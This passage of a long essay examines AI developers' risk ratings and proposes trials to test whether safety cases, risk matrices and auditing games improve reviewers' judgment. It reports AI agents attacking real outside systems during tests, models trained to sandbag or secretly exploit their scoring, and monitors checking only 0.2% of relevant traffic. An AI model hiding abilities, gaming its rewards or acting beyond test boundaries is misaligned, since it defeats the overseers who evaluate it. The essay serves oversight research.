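The summary gives no probability for any of these, but it is a little clearer about severity. For sabotage, a footnote gives the example of an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

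Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed very little for ten months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and the February report used almost the same words. In April, Anthropic still rated the risk as very low but said it was higher than for earlier models. The "very low" category was wide enough to include both the old level of risk and the new one.

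In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, which had given the risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again described the existing Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating to "low".

### Why "very low" became "low"

The change followed the AI Security Institute's tests in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July and that an agent acted against real targets on the internet in ten runs. It attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives "increased uncertainty" after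 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason for the new rating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its overall rating from eight claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and treats each as the product of its likelihood, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. This works like a risk matrix with a third axis, though most of the inputs are words rather than numbers.

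Multiplying probabilities that are expressed in words gives very uncertain results. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm if they did. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5–20% and "likely" for 55–80%. On those definitions, the chance that such a misalignment exists and safeguards fail to mitigate the harm would be between 1% (5% × 20%) and 9% (20% × 45%). Hardly anyone would call a 9% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe very low, so Anthropic presumably has smaller numbers in mind. But two reviewers who accept every claim could still disagree about the combined probability by a factor of nine, even before considering how bad the harm would be.

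Mowshowitz also noticed that the overall risk could not have been "very low" even without the new incidents. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic conceded that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and the security blog treats the higher rating as a precaution that the company's formal reasoning didn't require. That may be unfair, because uncertainty alone can raise an estimate. Suppose Anthropic had put the risk at 0.1% and now thinks there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true risk is 5%. Its estimate should rise to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times the original. Readers can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic thinks its models are more dangerous or has become less sure that they are safe.

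### What would show that a rating was wrong?

A few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that a rating of "very low" was right, so lesser failures are more informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that affected the rating for known weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The fault also stopped Anthropic from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged. The February rating of "very low but not negligible" relied partly on a safeguard that was switched off for about 50,000 people, and Anthropic revised the rating in August. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, so someone who checked the February rating only by looking for harm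 would have concluded that it was sound.

Evidence against a rating can exist before anyone finds it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests that a faulty setup had connected to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic didn't know about it when it published its February ratings, which focused on that model, and anyone who scored those ratings in June would have counted no break-ins. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in July missed the case because it left out some of the tests with internet access. The company found it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

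A developer would need to attach predictions to its risk rating, about events that someone will look for, before the rating could be scored. Anthropic could state the probability that a model will break into an outside system in the next six months, or that its monitoring will miss a serious incident. It could also predict whether it will raise its own rating, which would be very easy to check. Standard scoring rules for forecasts could then measure the predictions' accuracy. The scores would show how well the company knows its own models and safeguards, but not whether its estimate of the chance of catastrophe is accurate.

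Outside reviewers can also check risk ratings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two organisations can therefore agree on a "low" rating and still disagree about whether a warning should have gone off. That disagreement is more useful than the shared rating because people can investigate it.

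Reviewers' access also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR's November review, by contrast, drew on extensive private data. Even when well-informed reviewers agree with a rating, their agreement shows only that the rating is reliable, and it could still be inaccurate.

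According to the security blog, the ratings are less informative than the report's specific accounts of what went wrong. For example, Anthropic's monitor checked only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which all the cyber incidents behind the new rating occurred. If the monitor sampled that traffic at random, it had about a 2% chance of checking at least one of ten incidents. A board could act on that figure by paying for more monitoring. But the changed rating got more attention. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) emphasised the higher misalignment rating, and according to The Next Web, so did most other coverage.

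### Numbers instead of categories

A numerical risk model splits a risk into steps and estimates each one. The hospital company might suppose that 200 subscribers a year will seriously try to attack a hospital, that 25% of them will get a working attack out of the AI model, that monitoring will miss 2% of those attacks, and that 10% of the missed attacks will shut a hospital down. Multiplying these gives 0.1 shutdowns a year, or one every ten years.

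The result looks more precise than it is. If each of the four estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be nine times too high or too low. The true rate might be anywhere from about one shutdown a year to one in 90 years, a range barely more informative than a rating of "moderate".

The model still has advantages over a matrix. If better monitoring halves the share of attacks that get through, the risk estimate halves too, whereas the risk might stay in the same cell of a matrix. Readers can see which estimate matters most and argue about it. The company can correct individual steps after release, for example by counting how many attacks its monitoring caught late. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* favours a similar approach based on attack trees, which map the routes an attacker could take, although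 it was written by people who are building a tool of that kind.

Companies have no data for many of the inputs, so they must ask experts. Averaging several independent judgments usually helps, as it did for the UK intelligence analysts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that also asks experts questions whose answers the organisers already know, then gives more weight to the experts who do well. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 earlier studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They used some of these questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. The weighted judgments scored better than a simple average in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combined accuracy with how informative the answers were.

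This is better evidence than anyone has produced for risk matrices, though Cooke was assessing his own method. It also comes from questions with known answers, and experts who do well on those may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. No published study appears to have checked a numerical model of catastrophic AI risk against later events, or tested whether boards make better decisions with such a model than with a risk matrix rating.

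## How to test whether a protocol improves judgment

To test whether a protocol improves judgment, researchers need a group that uses it, a group that doesn't, and a way to tell which group judged better. The last is the hardest to arrange because nobody knows the true chance that a newly released model will contribute to a disaster. Researchers therefore have to ask both groups questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

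### Five sources of right answers

| Source | When researchers know the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases with a calculable answer | Before the trial | Participants never have to search for missing facts |
| Models with a planted flaw | Before the trial | Natural flaws may be easier or harder to find |
| Safety cases with planted errors | Before the trial | The researchers have to guess which mistakes real developers make |
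| Older models with a known record | Before the trial | Participants may remember what happened |
| Forecasts of near-term events | Within months | Only fairly common events will happen in time |

Tests with invented cases take the fewest resources, and the 2018 tribe experiment on ACH shows how to write such a case. In an AI version, researchers could tell participants that a red team's attacks succeed 3% of the time, monitoring stops half of the successful ones, and outsiders will make 100 independent attempts next month. Each attempt then has a 1.5% chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or 78%. Half the participants could read these facts in a plain paragraph and half in a safety case or beside a risk matrix. The trial would show whether the format makes people more or less likely to repeat the hospital board's mistake.

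Researchers could take a sound safety case and make copies with one fault each. One copy might lack the evidence for a sub-claim, while another might use tests of the model alone to support a claim about a person using the model. Reviewers would then estimate the probability that each case justifies its conclusion. Some copies must stay sound, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. This would test one of Graydon's hypotheses about safety cases. It would also be a more direct measure than the coherence, usefulness and informativeness scores that *LLMs as Judges* used for automatic reviews.

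The closest published experiment used records of AI safety research instead of safety cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that 25 auditors could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones after spending 90 minutes on each. Pooling the auditors' reports did uncover more of the faults.

Researchers could take the test results a developer had before releasing an older model, remove names and dates, and ask reviewers to predict what happened in the six months after release. The set should include models that caused no trouble. Afterwards, the researchers should ask reviewers whether they recognised any models, and discard any answer about a model the reviewer recognised.

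OpenAI has run a similar test on a measurement method rather than on reviewers. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which replays realistic conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) checks such estimates against what happened. The researchers made the estimates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For smaller changes, its estimates were more accurate than the previous rate in only three of nine categories.

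A developer can check its predictions about common misbehaviour soon after release. It could use the same outcomes to score reviewers' predictions. Reviewers could predict the rates of misbehaviour with and without the simulation's results, and the developer could compare their errors a few months later.

### Auditing games

Planting flaws is the most researched method so far. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Researchers at Anthropic ran a well-known game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the flaw. That is encouraging, but three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game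 also had no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) corrected that omission. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during tests. The red team gave some of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms. A separate team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models and give a probability that each was sandbagging.

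The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They gave each harmless model a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and gave 25% to a sandbagging model codenamed Cedar. They wrote in their report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, which can bring out a hidden ability. This time they caught Cedar and classified two models correctly.

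This is good evidence that capable auditors can be confidently wrong. It is much weaker evidence about which protocol to use, because there was no comparison team using different methods. The auditors had also spent 160 hours on the same models before they tried retraining, so extra time may explain some of the improvement.

Sheshadri and colleagues made comparison easier by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 14 kinds of flaw into 56 models, then ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the flaw in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many varied text fragments to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

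Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. It fell to 30.9% when the agent could read summaries of automated tests. The summaries helped the agent find models that agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it missed other flaws that it usually found by chatting. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test suspicions from the summaries. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate further, to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have.

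This experiment has the structure that outcome validation requires, except that its users are AI agents, and a human reviewer might not be distracted in the same way. It still supports Mandel and Tetlock's warning that an extra procedure can displace better work, and it shows why researchers should score the final conclusion as well as the quality of the evidence.

Researchers who use AI auditors should try several. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed widely about how often the same model complied with harmful requests.

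### The Brier score

Counting correct classifications wastes information, because a reviewer who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%. The Brier score uses the whole probability. For each case, researchers subtract the outcome (1 if the system is flawed, 0 if it isn't) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* cases:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

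Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose three of ten systems are flawed, and three reviewers assess them all.

| Reviewer's answers | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every system | (3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 30% for every system | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the flawed systems, 20% for the rest | (3 × 0.4² + 7 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.076 |

Knowing how common flaws are improves the score slightly, from 0.25 to 0.21. The reviewer who said 60% and 20% was too cautious about both groups, but still improved the score far more by knowing which systems have flaws.

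By this measure, the auditors in the sandbagging game scored about 0.63 before they could retrain the models and 0.45 afterwards. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. However, Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities. To win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, so an auditor who thought 70% had a reason to report a higher number.

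The Brier score removes that incentive. An auditor who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, which is worse. Auditors always do best in expectation by reporting what they believe, and participants should hear this before they start.

A better Brier score does not guarantee a better decision, because the score gives equal weight to missed flaws and false alarms. If a board thinks releasing a flawed system is nine times as bad as delaying a sound one, it should delay any system whose chance of being flawed is above 10%. It would delay all ten systems whether it followed the reviewer who said 30% throughout or the much more accurate reviewer who said 60% and 20%. A trial should therefore also ask participants whether they would release each system, and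 weight their mistakes by severity.

### What the protocol has to beat

Suppose a safety case takes six hours to review and a plain report of the same evidence takes two. To test the safety case, researchers could compare four ways of reaching a judgment.

| Group | Material | Time for each judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | Plain report | One person, two hours |
| Protocol | Safety case | One person, six hours |
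| Free time | Plain report | One person, six hours |
| Averaged judgments | Plain report | Three people, two hours each |

If the protocol group does better than the group without one, the reason might be its four extra hours of thought. Comparing it with the free-time group, which gets the same four hours but no protocol, tests this explanation. Members of the free-time group can reread the report, look for similar cases or write down objections to their own views, as experienced reviewers would do anyway. If reviewers who write a safety case do no better than this group, the safety case has added structure but no benefit beyond the extra time.

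Averaging matters because it is an easy alternative that needs no training. When three reviewers give a flawed system 20%, 50% and 80%, their penalties are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Their average answer is 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. The penalty for an average answer can never exceed the average penalty, and it is lower whenever people disagree. Averaging also helped the UK intelligence analysts when ACH did not. If the average of three quick opinions is more accurate than one long review, a company should spend its six hours collecting quick opinions.

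Researchers can calculate the averages from the no-protocol group's answers without recruiting anyone else. They should also average the protocol group's answers, because a protocol that leads its users to make the same mistake could look good for one reviewer but bad for a committee.

The information the no-protocol group receives should depend on the protocol. Safety cases and risk matrices organise evidence, so both groups should start with the same findings. Red teaming produces evidence, so the no-protocol group should receive everything in the company's file, including how earlier models fared after release, except the red team's report. Without the rest of the file, the trial would compare people who have information with people who have none, and almost any report would look useful.

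The groups also have to work at the same time on the same kind of case. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool that suggests questions for Colorado staff to ask when deciding unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, and the questions were substantially better than those in past records. But in a randomised trial on real past claims, staff without the tool did just as well. Relying on past records and users' opinions would have led the researchers to recommend a tool with no measurable benefit to quality or speed.

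A trial should record what participants think before they see the protocol's result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that reviewers estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate, to reduce bias. In an experiment, the first estimate would also show whether the protocol changed anyone's mind. If participants' first and final estimates have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first estimate cuts the number of participants needed by a quarter.

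### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The difference between the groups in the tribe experiment was *d* = 0.43, which is a reasonable size to plan for, although there ACH users did worse. With the usual significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

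*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. With *d* = 0.43, *n* is about 85. A trial with 25 people per group, like the tribe experiment, has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. An effect of 0.2 might still be worth having for a decision about a powerful model, but researchers would need 392 people in each group to detect it.

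These numbers are hard to reach but not unusual. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how access to AI affects people's performance. The trials they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would have about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43.

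More reviewers can't make up for too few cases. If 170 reviewers all assess the same safety case, the trial shows only how well the protocol works on that case. Ten varied cases per reviewer would support a broader conclusion and give a steadier score for each reviewer.

Boards are harder to study than individuals because five executives who discuss a case and agree on a probability produce only one observation. Comparing 85 boards with 85 others would require 850 executives. It makes more sense to test individuals first, then use small mock boards to check whether any benefit remains after discussion.

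### Trials with few experts

Even 170 qualified people may be hard to find. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that meaningful risk estimates need experts who understand both AI development and the relevant field, such as cybersecurity, and that very few people do.

In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without the protocol, on different cases. Half start with the protocol and half start without it. Because researchers compare people with themselves, differences in skill between people affect the result less. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, a crossover trial with about 45 people can be as precise as a trial with 170 people who each work only with or only without the protocol.

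Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, ran a trial of this type with 71 students. Each student had 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without it to find faults in a shopping chatbot. On average, 14.2% of a student's attempts succeeded with assistance and 4.0% without it. But the students often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. Park and colleagues did not measure whether the students judged the chatbot's overall safety more accurately with assistance, so the trial shows that the design is practical but does not settle whether assistance improves judgment.

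A crossover works best when the protocol gives people something researchers can remove, such as a red-team report or a coloured rating. It works badly when the protocol teaches a way of thinking, because someone who has just learned to search a safety case for missing arguments will probably keep doing it in a later session without the protocol. This makes the protocol look less useful than it is.

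A company could stagger the introduction of methods that people can't unlearn. Suppose it has 12 review teams and trains three each quarter, in random order. In the first three quarters, it can compare trained teams with teams still waiting, while both assess current models. Every team has the protocol by the end of the year, so managers may find this easier to accept than a permanent comparison group. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought researchers underused these phased introductions, which companies often carry out anyway.

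Twelve teams are still a small sample, however many people they contain. Colleagues share habits and talk to each other, so their answers are not independent. With five people per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, a simple trial that assigns whole teams to one method needs 40% more people than one that assigns individuals, or 119 per group instead of 85. Reviewers may also pass the method on to a team that is still waiting. A single company's staggered trial could probably detect only a large benefit, but several companies could use the same plan and combine their results.

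Researchers can save experts for questions only experts can answer. Students or AI agents could help find confusing instructions and discard cases that everyone gets right. The final trial should still include the people who will use the protocol, because a method that helps a beginner may slow down an expert.

### How evaluation results have changed people's estimates

Some recent studies have measured how experts change their risk estimates when they learn evaluation results. The most informative is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. It followed a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models available in mid-2025.

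Before learning the results, 77 forecasters predicted how many beginners would complete all the core tasks. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, not a statistically significant difference. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, with median predictions of 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small, but the result suggests that experts in a hazard may not be the best people to predict an evaluation's results.

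The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Fewer than half of the estimates moved in the expected direction after a surprising result. That could be sensible, since beginners' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk, or it could mean that people were reluctant to change their minds. The study can't show which, because nobody will know the true risk in 2028. It also can't isolate the effect of the results, because the forecasters saw one another's predictions too. Parry and colleagues could have measured that effect separately by withholding the results from a random half of the forecasters until after the second survey.

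People can change their forecasts more when they imagine a result than when they see it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% when they imagined that AI models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Asking the same people again after a real result would show whether their estimates change as much as their earlier answers implied.

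A more basic problem is that experts may misunderstand the question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a cybersecurity study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then described the hardest test task that an AI model could solve. The experts raised the probability to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the test. The experts disagreed widely, only seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

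In a later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, as the tasks became harder. One expert gave the same estimate however hard the task was, and another apparently overlooked the starting figure. A trial should therefore include a few questions that check whether participants understood the evidence. Otherwise researchers might blame the protocol for errors caused by a badly worded form.

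Each of these studies measured how much evidence changed people's estimates of risk, but none could measure whether the estimates became more accurate. Researchers could measure both by giving an evaluation report to a random half of the participants and asking all of them to predict events over the following three months.

### Objections to testing

Such trials cannot test the accuracy of direct forecasts of catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. If the true risk is 0.1%, a reviewer who estimates 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected Brier score is worse by only 0.000081, a difference no realistic trial could detect.

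Researchers can test whether a protocol improves judgments about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model can conceal an ability or whether a monitor will detect an attack. Improving these judgments wouldn't prove that the protocol helps people estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But if it made people worse at these simpler questions, a developer would need a good reason to trust it for the harder estimate.

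The rarity of flaws also affects how to interpret a trial that uses planted ones. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If 30% of the models in the trial have flaws, 77% of the reviewer's warnings are correct. If only 1% of real models have flaws, only 7% of the warnings are correct. Participants should know how common flaws are in the trial, and researchers should vary the proportion to see whether participants adjust.

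Artificial tasks are a more serious problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to flaws that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same dependence in their experiment. On the models hardest to audit, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had used only the easiest models would have recommended several tools that fail on harder ones.

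Planted flaws could make a protocol look better or worse than it is. Narrow training may leave traces that make a flaw easier to find, but a flaw that a red team hides deliberately may be harder to find than one that arises by accident in training. Researchers should plant flaws in several ways and test whether the protocol helps with all of them. If it does, the natural next step is a staggered trial in real offices, because a laboratory can't reproduce the pressure of a launch deadline or a chief executive who wants good news.

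Models will change during a long trial, but a trial of people's judgment can be short. Reviewers could assess ten short files in two afternoons, and researchers could finish within a couple of months if they had prepared the cases in advance. The files can describe last year's models, because the trial tests whether the protocol helps people reason from evidence. When participants use a live model, the developer should guarantee a fixed version. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update and the team could no longer use the earlier version. A company would still need to repeat the trial when the evidence changes, for instance when models become better at recognising tests.

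Developers may also tune a protocol to the cases that researchers use to test it. A red-team method could become good at finding 14 known flaws but miss a fifteenth. Public sets of flawed models, such as the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, are useful for developing methods, but the final trial needs secret cases prepared by someone with no stake in the protocol. The researchers should also publish their plan before the trial, including how they will score the answers, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure later.

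Secret cases are expensive because human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted organisations to share the cost of a common library of tasks. That would make trials cheaper, but the more organisations use a case, the sooner its answer will leak.

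## Whether waiting for evidence costs more than adopting without it

While a protocol is being trialled, a developer still has to decide whether to use it. The developer may be falsely reassured until the trial ends if it adopts a bad protocol, or go without a good one if it waits. The better choice depends on how likely the protocol is to help, how long the trial takes, and whether the developer would stop using a protocol that failed.

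### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a protocol has a 60% chance of improving a developer's release decisions, which is worth 10 points a year, and a 40% chance of making them worse through false assurance, which costs 10 points a year. The protocol will be relevant for five years, and a one-year trial would show for certain whether it helps. (The numbers are only an illustration. Zero points means carrying on without the protocol.) The developer has three options:

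- Adopt the protocol for good. The developer expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points a year, for a total of 10.
- Test first, and adopt the protocol only if it works. The developer gains nothing in the first year, then has a 60% chance of 10 points a year for four years, for a total of 24.
- Adopt now, test alongside, and drop the protocol if it fails. The developer expects 2 points in the first year and the same 24 afterwards, for a total of 26.

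Testing adds at least 14 points, while adopting before the test instead of after it adds only 2. A developer that adopts first can easily lose those 2 points by keeping a protocol that fails the test. The protocol has a 40% chance of being harmful, and keeping a harmful one for the last four years subtracts 40 points, so a developer that never drops failed protocols loses an expected 16 of its 26 points. If it drops them 20% of the time, its expected score is 26 − 0.8 × 16, or 13.2. Adopting first beats testing first only if the developer drops failed protocols more than 87.5% of the time.

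Other assumptions move that threshold a long way. In this table, the totals for adopting now assume that the developer drops every failure.

| Change to the example | Test first | Adopt now, test alongside | Share of failures the developer must drop for adopting now to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 26 | More than 87.5% |
| The trial takes three years | 12 | 18 | More than 25% |
| The trial has a 50% chance of being inconclusive | 16 | 18 | More than 75% |
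| Benefit and harm are both three times as large in the first year | 24 | 30 | More than 62.5% |
| Only the harm is three times as large in the first year | 24 | 18 | Adopting now never wins |
| The protocol has only a 40% chance of helping | 16 | 14 | Adopting now never wins |

A slow trial favours adopting now because the developer waits longer and has less time to use what it learns. If the trial took four years, testing first would yield 6 points, which is worse than adopting permanently without a trial.

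In the table, the developer is assumed to use the protocol even after an inconclusive trial, since the odds still favour it. A developer that tests first and uses the protocol only if the trial proves that it works would expect 12 points instead of 16, barely more than from adopting it permanently.

A dangerous first year is a reason to act at once, as people often argue, if the protocol is more likely to reduce the danger than to add to it. But if false assurance from an untested protocol could lead a board to release a model that does lasting damage, the first year may be the worst time to rely on one. In the original example, testing first is better than adopting now once the possible harm in that year exceeds 15 points, however reliably the developer drops failures.

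The disagreement may come mainly from the last row. Mandel and Tetlock think most ideas that seem good fail when someone tests them, so they might put the chance of success below 50%. Someone who expects executives without a protocol to talk themselves into every launch would put it higher.

Testing a protocol while it is in use also requires a comparison group that isn't using it yet. If half of a company's review teams wait for this reason, the first year is worth 1 point instead of 2, and the company must drop about 94% of the protocols that fail testing for adopting now to be the better choice.

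### Did the experiments change the guidance on ACH?

Nobody knows how often organisations drop protocols that have failed. Intelligence work is one case to check, because guidance published in the past few years could have taken account of the disappointing experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

American policy had little to reverse because Directive 203 never named ACH. ODNI's amendments since 2015 deal with annual training and the official who hears complaints about analysis, and they leave in place the general requirement to use methods that reduce bias.

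British police guidance is more informative. The College of Policing published its *Professional guidance to analysis* in 2025, seven years after the tribe experiment. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* states that the British government helped fund that experiment. The guidance still suggests ACH for testing hypotheses and states that ACH "allows the analyst to overcome common analytical pitfalls", including cognitive biases. It also refers readers to *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, a defence handbook whose 2013 edition featured ACH prominently, as Dhami and colleagues noted. Police forces are not intelligence agencies, but the separate ACH guidance note that the College lists came from Defence Intelligence and the government's head of intelligence analysis.

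No agency appears to have publicly withdrawn ACH, which looks like lock-in but could have other explanations. The experiments were mostly small, and none showed that ACH does serious damage. The police guidance also cites ACH's audit trail as a benefit, and an analyst might want one even if the answers are no better. A national group of analysts is now reviewing the guidance, so it may still change. Agencies may also have changed internal training that outsiders cannot see.

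The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Case for analytic tradecraft reform* warns that official methods could become "a performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It still argues that testing competing hypotheses is more important now that AI tools can do it at scale. Faster software would address analysts' complaint that the techniques take too long, but not the finding that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) fails to improve accuracy.

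Agencies do use research in some of their guidance. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that academic research informed its table of probability terms, which aims to match what an average reader understands by each one. In that table "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, compared with 20–45% in the American directive. Adjusting a table of words is probably easier than abandoning a method that agencies have taught for two decades, so this example is little evidence of how often they would drop a failed protocol.

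### A checklist that passed its first test

Surgeons had outcome data before they widely adopted the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, a 19-item list meant to improve communication and consistency in the operating theatre. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries and reported the results in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

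The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Anyone who believed that figure would have struggled to defend another year of testing. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one, which let researchers see what happened in ordinary hospitals. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption in 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

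The checklist may still have prevented some deaths, since the confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small fall was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,370 procedures after adoption. But the study is strong evidence against anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

One explanation is that hospitals ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Ontario had not required formal team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) summarises a reply in which Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the reported compliance. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

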